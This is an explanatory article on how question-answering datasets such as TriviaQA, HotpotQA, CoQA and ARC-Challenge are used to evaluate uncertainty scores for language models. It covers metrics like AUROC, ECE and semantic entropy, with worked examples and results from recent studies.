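# Question-answering benchmarks for uncertainty estimation in language models: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, CoQA and ARC-Challenge

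## How a question-answering dataset tests uncertainty estimates

Uncertainty estimation means giving each of a language model's answers a score for how likely it is to be wrong. With a confidence score, a higher number means the answer is more likely to be right. To test these scores, researchers usually have a model answer hundreds or thousands of questions from a dataset that includes the right answers, then check whether the model's wrong answers got the high uncertainty scores. Four datasets are often used: TriviaQA (trivia questions), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts), CoQA (conversations about a passage) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science).

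Uncertainty scores are needed because a language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point to invented legal precedents, untrue facts in news articles and a risk to human life in radiology. With a usable score, a system can treat its doubtful answers differently. In the simplest arrangement, which Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, the system accepts an answer whose confidence reaches a preset threshold and otherwise replies that it does not know. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, add other uses, such as checking the answer against an outside source, sending the question to a stronger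 model or handing the case to a human expert. Each of these takes time or money, and refusing to answer loses some answers that would have been right. A score is therefore worth using only if it picks out the errors well, which has to be measured.

### Why question answering became the usual test

A model's uncertainty has no ground truth, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) notes, so researchers test an uncertainty score against another quantity that does have one, usually correctness. They then need a task where correctness is easy to establish. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives this as a reason for choosing question answering over summarization, where judging the output takes expensive human evaluation. Careful readers are less likely to disagree about who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed* than about whether a summary is good.

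Recent papers still use question answering to test uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls short-form question answering a standard setting and includes 1,000 TriviaQA questions in its own comparison. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses three text datasets, two of which are TriviaQA and HotpotQA. However, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) warns that uncertainty may show up differently in summarization, translation or creative writing, and a good result on trivia is not evidence about those tasks.

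### The test, step by step

Wang and Zhang's benchmark is a convenient example, because it spells out each stage.

1. The researchers draw a fixed sample of questions. Wang and Zhang took 500 from each dataset, after setting aside 50 for tuning.
2. The model gives the answer that the researchers will grade. They often run it at a low temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of words), which keeps the answer close to the model's most probable one.
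3. The method under test produces an uncertainty score. Some methods ask the model to state a probability in its own words, which is called verbalized confidence. Others read the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. A third family has the model answer the same question several more times at a higher temperature and measures how far the samples agree; semantic entropy, which groups the samples by meaning first, is the best-known member. Wang and Zhang drew 5 such samples per question, Farquhar and colleagues 10, and Xia and colleagues 20.
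4. A program, or a second language model acting as judge, compares the graded answer with the reference answer and gives it a correctness label, right or wrong.
5. A metric summarizes how well the scores from step 3 match the labels from step 4.

The last step uses only a score and a correctness label for each answer, so the wording of the questions no longer matters. This makes it easy to compare methods on equal terms. In Wang and Zhang's study, the sampling-based methods all scored the same set of answers, so any difference between them came from the scores. But changing the labels also changes the result, even when the model and the scores stay the same. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often don't state their rule for judging an answer correct, and then compare figures based on different rules.

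### Ranking: AUROC by hand

Suppose a model has answered five invented questions. The confidence column is 1 minus the uncertainty score.

| Question | Model's answer | Label | Uncertainty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | right | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Which planet is the largest? | Jupiter | right | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Who painted *The Night Watch*? | Vermeer | wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 |
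| When did the Suez Canal open? | 1869 | right | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Who composed *Norma*? | Verdi | wrong | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A good uncertainty score should rank the two wrong answers above the three right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. (Kuhn and colleagues give the same pairwise reading, but their sentence swaps "correct" and "incorrect".) A perfect uncertainty score has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

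Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The *Norma* answer, at 0.70, scores higher than all three right answers. The *Night Watch* answer, at 0.30, scores higher than Canberra and Jupiter but lower than the Suez Canal, at 0.40. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair.

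The curve in the name plots the share of wrong answers flagged (vertical axis) against the share of right answers flagged by mistake (horizontal axis) as the threshold is lowered from a level that flags no answer. Here, lowering the threshold first flags *Norma*, so the curve rises to 1/2. The Suez Canal is flagged next, a false alarm that moves the curve 1/3 to the right. Then *The Night Watch* is flagged and the curve reaches the top. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 5/6.

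The accuracy-rejection curve is closer to what a user would notice. It shows the accuracy of the remaining answers as the system refuses more of the uncertain ones. With all five answers kept, accuracy is 60%. Refusing the most uncertain answer raises it to 75%. The next answer refused is a correct one, so accuracy falls to 67%. Refusing a third raises it to 100%, and it stays there when a fourth is refused. Averaging the five accuracies gives a simple estimate of the area under the curve, 0.80. Xia and colleagues abbreviate this area as AUARC, and Farquhar and colleagues as AURAC. Unlike AUROC, it depends directly on how many of the original answers were correct, so even a perfect ordering of these five would reach only 0.87.

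### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it does not test whether their values match how often the model is correct. Calibration measures that match. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct.

Since a single answer is either right or wrong, one can check this only over groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

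ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and n the number in total. Take two bins for the five answers, split at 0.5. The lower bin holds only *Norma*, with confidence 0.30 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.30. The upper bin holds the other four, with average confidence 0.7625 and accuracy 0.75, a gap of 0.0125. ECE is 1/5 × 0.30 + 4/5 × 0.0125 = 0.07, which looks excellent. With ten bins, the number Wang and Zhang used, every answer sits alone in its bin and ECE jumps to 0.33. In the wide bin, too much confidence in Vermeer had cancelled out too little confidence in the right answers. Samples of several hundred answers soften this effect, though the choice of bins still matters.

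The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the label y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for the five answers is 0.16, where lower is better. More than half of it comes from the Vermeer answer, because squaring gives confident errors the most weight. The score depends on both calibration and ranking, so a poor value alone does not show which of the two is at fault.

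To see how far ranking and calibration can come apart, keep the five answers and change only the confidence:

| Confidence in the five answers, in order | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The scores in the second row rank the answers in the same order as those in the first, so the AUROC is the same, but they are badly overconfident for a model that got three out of five right. The scores in the third row are perfectly calibrated but don't help find errors.

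One model can be much better calibrated than another but slightly worse at assigning higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. When Wang and Zhang had models reason step by step and then state a confidence, GPT-5-mini on CoQA had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.68. The much smaller Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.64, close to the worst in their results, but a higher AUROC of 0.73.

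Whether ranking or calibration matters depends on how the estimates are used. A hospital whose staff can review the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers needs only a good ranking, while a rule such as "show the answer if it is at least 90% likely to be right" needs calibrated numbers. AUROC has become the main measure in research on free-text answers, partly because many sampling-based scores have no natural scale from 0 to 1. Researchers must map these scores onto that scale before computing ECE, so the result reflects the mapping as well as the score. Wang and Zhang therefore treat ECE and Brier values for those methods as secondary evidence. Kuhn and colleagues go further and argue that a proper Brier score is unattainable for free text, because it would require the total probability of every possible phrasing of the right answer. That objection applies to probabilities taken from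 the model's word choices, but less so to a confidence level given in the model's output.

### The four datasets

The example questions below come from the papers that introduced the datasets, one of them shortened.

| Dataset | Kind of question | Text supplied? | Form of the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia from quiz websites | Documents in the original task; often none in uncertainty tests | Short free text, mostly names | Who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*? (Jack Higgins) |
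| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts, usually from two Wikipedia articles | Wikipedia paragraphs in the original task; sometimes none in uncertainty tests | Short free text, sometimes yes or no | What was the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before "Apple" came out? (Malfunkshun) |
| CoQA | Successive questions in a conversation | Yes, a passage and the earlier turns | Free text, often a few words | How many? (Three, after a question about visitors) |
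| ARC-Challenge | School science exam questions | No; a collection of science sentences is optional | One of usually four options | Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it? (luster) |

A question is closed-book if the model must answer it without a supporting text, and open-book if the model is given one. A closed-book error on TriviaQA often occurs because the model never learned a fact or cannot recall it, while an open-book error on CoQA is more likely to occur because the model misread the passage or failed to follow the conversation.

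None of the four datasets was built to test uncertainty. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, wanted a harder test of reading comprehension. They mention in a footnote that their data could be used to study when a model should abstain, but leave this to future work. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, wanted to test reasoning across several documents, and marked the supporting sentences so that a system could explain its answer. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018), in *CoQA*, wanted questions that make sense only given earlier ones. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected science questions that simple text search could not answer.

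The datasets' creators wanted questions with one clear answer, so unanswerable questions are rare; in CoQA they make up 1.3%. This makes errors easy to count, but the datasets contain few questions that even a very well-informed person should be unsure about. Xia and colleagues make this criticism of existing datasets in general, and call for a new one designed to let researchers control how ambiguous the questions are.

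### Difficulty belongs to the model and the setup too

A dataset's difficulty is more usefully defined as the share of its questions that a given model gets wrong under a given setup than as a fixed property of the dataset, as when people call HotpotQA hard and CoQA easy. The setup includes the prompt, any supplied text and the rule for marking answers. The share of wrong answers affects every comparison between datasets because it determines the mix of right and wrong answers on which a metric is computed.

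The error rate on a given dataset depends heavily on the model. In Wang and Zhang's step-by-step runs, Qwen3-4B got 52% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, 74% of HotpotQA and 18% of CoQA. GPT-5-mini got 11%, 38% and 4% wrong. Both models had their highest error rate on HotpotQA and their lowest on CoQA, but GPT-5-mini's error rate on HotpotQA was lower than Qwen3-4B's on TriviaQA.

The setup can affect accuracy as much. Yang and colleagues tested one model on HotpotQA's development questions in two setups. It matched the reference answer exactly on 44% of the questions when given ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, and on 25% when it had to use paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia. Kuhn and colleagues found that a model called OPT answered 50.6% of TriviaQA questions and 82.3% of CoQA questions correctly, but they ran TriviaQA closed-book and CoQA open-book. The gap therefore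 reflects both the difference in questions and the help of a passage in CoQA.

Even a dataset selected for difficulty is hard only relative to the models or programs used to select its questions. HotpotQA's development and test questions are what remained after Yang and colleagues removed a set of mostly single-fact questions and those that a 2018 model answered correctly with high confidence. ARC-Challenge consists of questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one based on text search and the other on how often words occur together. When Clark and colleagues gave the search program a different collection of text, its score on the same questions rose from near zero to about the level of random guessing.

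## How agreement between sampled answers becomes a score

Consistency-based scores assume that a model that gives the same answer five times is more likely to be right than one that gives five different answers. Most of them follow the procedure that Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) set out in *Generating with Confidence*: sample several answers to a question, measure how similar each pair is, and combine the similarities into one number. The format of the answers affects every step. Yes/no questions leave little room for disagreement, but answers to a question that accepts any phrase can vary so much that a program must first work out which ones mean the same thing.

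### Vote share, semantic entropy and a graph score

Vote share is the simplest of these scores. If a model gives K answers a₁, …, a_K, and â is the most common one, then

vote share = (number of answers equal to â) / K

This confidence score works well when a program can easily check whether two answers are the same, as with option letters or numbers. In free text, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as votes for different answers.

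Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers first. Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the answers s that share a meaning c, and then take the entropy over meanings:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over the groups c

Here x is the question. The result is 0 if all the probability falls on one meaning, and it grows as the probability spreads out. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Counting these as three different answers gives

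−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94

With the two Paris answers in one group, the entropy is

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33

About two thirds of the original entropy came from wording, which says nothing about whether the model knows the capital.

An entailment model groups the answers. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a language model far smaller than the one under test, and put two answers in the same group only if each implied the other. They placed the question in front of each answer because "Paris" alone is not a statement and so implies nothing.

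In practice, the sampled answers cover only part of the total probability, so researchers usually rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1. Many commercial models don't reveal probabilities, but the count-based version of semantic entropy doesn't need them. It replaces p(c | x) with the share of samples that fall in group c. This also avoids a bias against long answers. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word pieces, so a long answer gets a low probability even when the model has little uncertainty about its content.

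Grouping forces a yes-or-no decision about meaning, which doesn't always fit. Lin and colleagues take the question of which city Zeus was the patron god of. The answers "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different. Their graph scores therefore treat each of the m sampled answers as a point and give each pair of points a weight w_jk between 0 and 1 for how similar the answers are. The degree of answer j is the sum of its weights, including a weight of 1 with itself:

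d_j = Σₖ w_jk

The degree matrix has these sums on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Adding up the diagonal and rescaling gives an uncertainty score:

degree score = 1 − (1/m²) Σⱼ d_j

The score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of sampled answers, as Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) write it in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*.

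The weights can come from an entailment model or from something much cheaper, such as the number of words two answers share divided by the number of different words in both. That measure is 1/2 for "Paris" and "It's Paris". It ignores word order and barely registers a "not". Suppose the model's ten samples are five times "Paris", four times "It's Paris" and once "London":

| Basis of comparison | Vote share | Count-based entropy | Degree score |
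|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Shared words | – | – | 0.38 |
| Meaning | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

The scores in the table describe the question as a whole, but Lin and colleagues point out that a user often wants to know about one particular answer. The degrees can also be used to score individual answers. When answers are compared by meaning, each Paris answer has a degree of 9 out of 10 and the London answer has 1 out of 10. If the answer to be graded is "London", its degree suggests low confidence even though the question-level scores still suggest low uncertainty.

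### Two options, four options or any phrase

If a model picks each answer at random, two of its samples agree half the time on a yes/no question and a quarter of the time on a question with four options. In free text, where it might pick from hundreds of names, they almost never agree. Five random samples are unanimous on 1 in 16 yes/no questions but on only 1 in 256 four-option questions. The top answer's vote share on a yes/no question can't fall below 0.6, because one of the two answers must get at least three of the five votes.

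The format also limits how many different scores are possible. Five samples can split into groups in seven ways, and each has its own count-based entropy:

| Group sizes | Entropy | Free text | Four options | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | possible | possible | possible |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 | possible | possible | possible |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 | possible | possible | possible |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 | possible | possible | – |
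| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 | possible | possible | – |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 | possible | possible | – |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 | possible | – | – |

The score can therefore take seven values in free text, six with four options and three with yes/no questions. Even ten samples allow only six values on a yes/no question. With so few values, many right and wrong answers get the same score, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. If the model's probabilities are available, using them instead of counts breaks many of these ties.

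Another problem is that HotpotQA and CoQA mix yes/no and free-text questions, which have different maximum entropies. If five samples split three to two on a yes/no question, the entropy is 0.67, the highest that five samples can give for two possible answers. If three samples on a free-text question name one person and the other two name two different people, the entropy is 0.95. AUROC compares these scores directly, so the yes/no answer ranks as more certain even though its samples are split as evenly as possible.

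Multiple choice does have one clear advantage: comparing option letters takes no entailment model, so there are no grouping errors.

### Grouping errors and long answers

Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping by hand on 300 generated answers. The entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. That accuracy is good, but one mistake can change the entropy a lot when few answers are sampled. If all five answers mean the same thing and the entailment model puts one in a separate group, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.50.

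Long answers make such splits more likely. Suppose the question is who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, and two sampled answers are "Jack Higgins" and "Jack Higgins, who published it in 1975". The longer answer implies the shorter one, but not the reverse, because the shorter one gives no date. A strict two-way test therefore puts them in different groups, even though they name the same author. Each added detail can cause another split, so the entropy of long answers can be high even when they all agree on the fact in question.

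Researchers differ in how strictly they apply the test. Lin and colleagues merge two answers if the entailment model assigns a higher probability to implication than to contradiction in both directions, which lets through some pairs that it scores as mostly neutral. Two papers that report a "number of semantic sets" may therefore count the sets differently.

The order of comparison can also matter, because the usual algorithm saves time by comparing a new answer with only one member of each existing group. This assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, which entailment models don't guarantee. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, counted how often the algorithm grouped two answers that failed the two-way test. On TriviaQA, with five samples per question, the average was 0.006 such pairs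 per question for one model and 0.012 for another. The problem therefore hardly matters for short answers, but the prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", so the figures are weak evidence about full sentences.

### Answers that a small sample misses

A model that chooses evenly among 100 names has an entropy of ln 100, or 4.61, but the entropy estimated from five samples can't exceed ln 5, or 1.61. With four answer options, the true maximum is ln 4, or 1.39, and five samples can give an estimate as high as 1.33. A small sample therefore understates uncertainty mostly in free text, where many possible answers never appear in the sample.

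Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a few days of collecting. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) borrow their solution in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. Meanings that occur only once in the sample are a sign that others are still missing. If n samples contain k different meanings, and f₁ of those occur once, a classic estimate of the total number of meanings is

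k × n / (n − f₁)

If ten samples contain four meanings, two of which appear only once, the formula estimates five meanings in all. It divides by zero if every sample has a different meaning, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a graph-based estimate. They also calculate that if the frequencies of meanings follow Zipf's law, with a few common meanings and a long tail of rare ones, ten samples should miss at least one meaning once there are more than four, so four-option questions are just within the limit.

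For five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, they measured the error by comparing entropy from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples, which also used the models' probabilities. On HotpotQA with its supporting text, the count-based version had a mean squared error of 0.09 to 0.68, depending on the model, and their correction lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.45. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset whose questions have up to 15 reference answers, the error was 1.64 to 2.04 and fell to between 0.69 and 0.83. The reference value is itself an estimate, but the difference between the datasets fits the explanation that a small sample misses more answers when more are possible.

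A better entropy estimate doesn't automatically find more errors. Underestimating entropy hurts AUROC when it lowers the scores of questions with many possible answers more than the others. Shrinking all the scores equally would leave AUROC unchanged. In tests by McCabe and colleagues, their corrected entropy did detect wrong answers better than the count-based version. The estimated number of meanings, used directly as an uncertainty score, did better still and beat most of the other methods they tried. *SENECA* (2026) presents another small-sample entropy estimator, which was more accurate than existing ones in tests on 72 distributions, and also applies it to language models.

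Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues attribute the loss to rescaling the group probabilities so that they sum to 1. Their example is the question of whose coronation William Walton's *Crown Imperial* was written for. In one scenario, the five sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8. In the other, each is half as probable, so the total is 0.4. Rescaling makes the two scenarios identical, so both have a semantic entropy of 1.55 bits (the paper prints 2, the value before grouping). Yet in the second scenario, the model would give an answer outside these five more than half the time.

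Evidential semantic entropy keeps the missing probability and spreads it evenly over all the meanings, including one for "any other answer". It also records one-way implications, so that "queen elizabeth ii" counts as a more specific version of "queen elizabeth". The two scenarios then score 1.83 and 2.20 bits. Across 40 experiments, with ten models on four datasets and five samples per question, the method won significantly more often than each of seven alternatives, but the margins are modest. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.832 against 0.817 for ordinary semantic entropy with Llama-2-7b, and 0.804 against 0.786 with a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model. The method needs the model's probabilities, and it doesn't suit long answers, because each is so improbable that nearly all the probability would count as missing.

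Drawing more samples helps, but some questions need fewer than others. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) keep a running estimate of the semantic entropy and track how uncertain that estimate is. They sample until the uncertainty falls below a set level, so easy questions get fewer samples than hard ones. The estimate also uses the answers' probabilities. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, all other answers share the remaining 0.05, so one sample is already informative. On average, the method matched the AUROC of Farquhar and colleagues' version with 59% of the samples, but it needs a small separate dataset to learn how many distinct meanings a question's answers usually have.

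### Do correct answers really agree more?

All these refinements assume that consistent answers tend to be correct. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on eight datasets: CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions for question answering, two for summarization, and three for turning questions into database queries. For each item, a model gave 30 answers, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. In question answering, an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer reached a threshold.

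They split the hypothesis into three claims:

- A correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
- Correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.
- A correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect one is.

Only the last claim is directly useful, because in practice no one knows which answers are correct. All three claims held on average on all eight datasets, and the differences were largest for the claim about similarity to correct answers.

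A score has to work on single questions, and a difference averaged over a dataset does not show that it does. On Natural Questions, where the average difference in similarity was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, Xiao and colleagues divided the questions into groups and tested each group separately. Groups needed about five questions, with 30 answers each, for 60% of them to show a significant difference. The design also favours the hypothesis in two ways. First, the study used word overlap to judge correctness and, in most tests, to measure similarity, and two answers that share words with the reference are likely to share words with each other. Second, high temperatures produce scattered wrong answers, and the difference was smaller when all the samples came from a temperature of 0.25.

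Still, the resulting scores were useful. Xiao and colleagues measured confidence in an answer by its average similarity to the other answers, which is the degree again. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA and 0.80 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.75 and 0.74 for the model's average word probability. Using a harmonic mean raised the CoQA figure to 0.85. A different graph score in their comparison had AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.20, so far below chance that its sign was probably reversed. Correcting the sign would give 0.82 and 0.80, the same as the simple average.

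In the database tasks, the hypothesis held less well for a model with extra training on that task. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such training may make a model's wrong answers less varied. If so, it could make a model more accurate but its remaining errors harder to find by sampling.

### When all the samples agree

In Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues' study, the Falcon model was asked which author created Sergeant Cuff and answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. It correctly answered "albedo" when asked for the astronomical term for how well a body reflects light. The sampled answers to each question all agreed, so semantic entropy was 0 in both cases. Vote share and the degree score can't distinguish such cases either, because they also measure disagreement. Evidential semantic entropy was 0.47 for the wrong answer and 0.28 for the right one, because the model had left more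 probability for answers outside the sample in the first case. It can make this distinction only when probabilities are available.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. They counted these errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a science dataset, for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

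Tan and colleagues then tested detection methods on the two kinds of error separately, with four models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.44 to 0.52 for self-consistent ones. This drop was almost inevitable, because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for having no disagreement. On the self-consistent errors, asking the model whether its answer was true and using the probability of "True" as the score still gave 0.68 to 0.75 (down from 0.80 to 0.85), and a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, reached 0.79 to 0.86. So the model often contains some evidence of the error that comparing samples doesn't reveal. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and a higher temperature would probably have made some of the repeated errors inconsistent.

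In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the same blind spot in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They ran six models on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. The table shows how the results change as we restrict them to answers with higher agreement. The last column covers a different signal, based on asking the model for its answer again.

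| Vote share at least | Answers | Wrong | AUROC of vote share | AUROC of asking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 9,744 | 924 | 0.806 | 0.895 |
| 0.750 | 9,036 | 574 | 0.729 | 0.876 |
| 0.875 | 8,173 | 334 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| 1.000 | 7,485 | 243 | 0.500 | 0.839 |

Of the unanimous answers, 97% were right. Vote share can't distinguish the 243 wrong ones from the rest, because every unanimous answer has a score of exactly 1. Its AUROC on these answers is therefore 0.500 by definition.

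Yu and colleagues ask the model for its answer again by taking one finished chain of reasoning, adding the words "The final answer is" and letting the model complete the sentence. The new answer matched the original in 87.6% of cases where the original was correct and in 24.7% where it was wrong. A simple classifier combines this match with the probabilities of the words in the new answer, and the full method also uses the word probabilities along the original chain. From a single chain, the full method reached an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.878 for an eight-sample vote. It took 2% longer than generating one answer, while the vote took 2.39 times as long. Combining the full method with the vote raised the average AUROC to 0.916.

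The comparison slightly favors the classifier, because it learns from answers already marked right or wrong, while a plain vote needs no training. But a trained classifier that used the votes and word probabilities without asking again reached only 0.871, so training alone doesn't explain the gain. All of these averages come from mathematics, and Yu and colleagues report mixed results when they applied the method to other subjects. A short trivia answer without a chain of reasoning would give the classifier much less information.

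### How many samples reasoning models need

Each extra sample from a reasoning model requires generating another long chain of reasoning. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra samples improve uncertainty estimates. They ran three open models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. From a pool of ten answers per question, they repeatedly drew two, five or eight and computed the AUROC of vote share, verbalized confidence, and the plain average of the two. They averaged verbalized confidence over the samples that gave the majority answer.

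| Score and number of samples | Mathematics | Science and technology | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Verbalized confidence, 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Vote share, 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share, 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Vote share, 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined, 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

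In science and technology, an eight-sample vote was only slightly better than asking the model once how sure it was. In all three areas, combining the two signals with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. The weighting made little difference as long as both signals were included.

The small number of possible scores probably explains part of this. With two samples, the vote share is either 1 or 0.5, so most answers tie. Verbalized confidence, on a scale up to 100, can separate them. The two signals were also least correlated when there were few samples, which is when combining them helped most. Law was an exception. Vote share reached 0.668 there with eight samples, while verbalized confidence reached only 0.594.

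Long reasoning itself seems to make vote share a less reliable sign of correctness. Del and colleagues ran one model, gpt-oss-20b, at high and low reasoning effort and found that, with equal compute, vote share separated right from wrong answers much less well at high effort. One possible reason is that the model already rejects alternatives within a single chain of reasoning, so fewer of them appear as final answers. Results from older models with short answers may therefore overstate how well sampling works on reasoning models.

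### Checking with a second model

If a model keeps repeating a mistake, a different model may not share it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal activations, and combined it with the probe on the first. On TriviaQA's self-consistent errors, this raised the AUROC range from 0.79–0.86 to 0.85–0.93. In a test on SciQ, a larger second model from a different family helped most, but even one with 3 billion parameters improved the result. The method needs labelled answers for training and access to both models' internal activations.

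Hamidieh and colleagues need only the generated text. They compare a model's answers with those of other models of similar size, and define cross-model disagreement as the extent to which the answers resemble each other less across models than within the one model. Adding this to the degree score gives a simple total:

total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers

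A model that always answers "Dickens" while the others answer "Collins" has a degree score of 0 but a high total.

The test used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and compared two answers from each model with ten answers from one, so the number of samples was equal. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on CoQA, and by less on TriviaQA. The CoQA gain was measured on few wrong answers, because the models got more than 90% of those questions right. Among the 5% of answers with the highest self-agreement, pooled over all the datasets, the wrong ones, which sampling from one model misses, had clearly more cross-model disagreement than the right ones.

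Disagreement between models doesn't show which of them is wrong. If only one model knows that Collins created Sergeant Cuff, its correct answer looks as doubtful as a lone mistake. This happened often enough on TriviaQA to affect the results. When the system refused its most doubtful answers first, cross-model disagreement alone left more errors among the remaining answers than the degree score did, and the total left fewer than either. The approach works best when a question has one correct answer that all the models would phrase alike. It also fails when the models have learned the same mistake, which is more likely if their training data overlap.

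## How a dataset's difficulty changes the metrics

Suppose a model answers two sets of 500 questions, getting 95% right on the easy set (25 errors) and 62% on the hard set (190 errors). GPT-5-mini had about these accuracies on CoQA and HotpotQA, respectively, in Wang and Zhang's benchmark. Several metrics will look much better on the easy set even if the uncertainty score detects errors equally well on both sets, or doesn't detect them at all.

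### Calibration error and the Brier score

If the model states a confidence of 90% for every answer, ECE is 0.05 on the easy set, where the confidence is slightly too low, and 0.28 on the hard set, where it is much too high. On both sets, a constant confidence can't distinguish correct answers from errors.

More generally, whatever confidences the model gives,

ECE ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|

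The difference on the right is the weighted average of the signed gaps in the bins, so bins where confidence is too high can cancel bins where it is too low. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so the gaps can't cancel and ECE can't be smaller than the difference.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves this bound and shows how much it matters in practice. Eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, a dataset in which common misconceptions lead to wrong answers. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but every model's median confidence was between 80 and 100 on both datasets. ECE therefore fell mainly because accuracy rose towards a nearly constant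 confidence.

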